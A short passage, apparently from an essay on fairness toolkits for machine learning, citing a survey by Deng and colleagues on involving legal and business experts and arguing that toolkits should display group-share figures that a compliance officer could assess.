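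The person who confirms them will often not be a developer. In Deng and colleagues' survey, 21 of the 27 people who answered said they would involve legal or regulatory experts in a fairness problem, and 20 would involve experts on the business. Their interviewees liked charts they could show to colleagues who don't write code. A lender's compliance officer could probably judge whether 30% is the right share for B, and whether the bank has a good reason to depart from it, but only if the toolkit shows that number.
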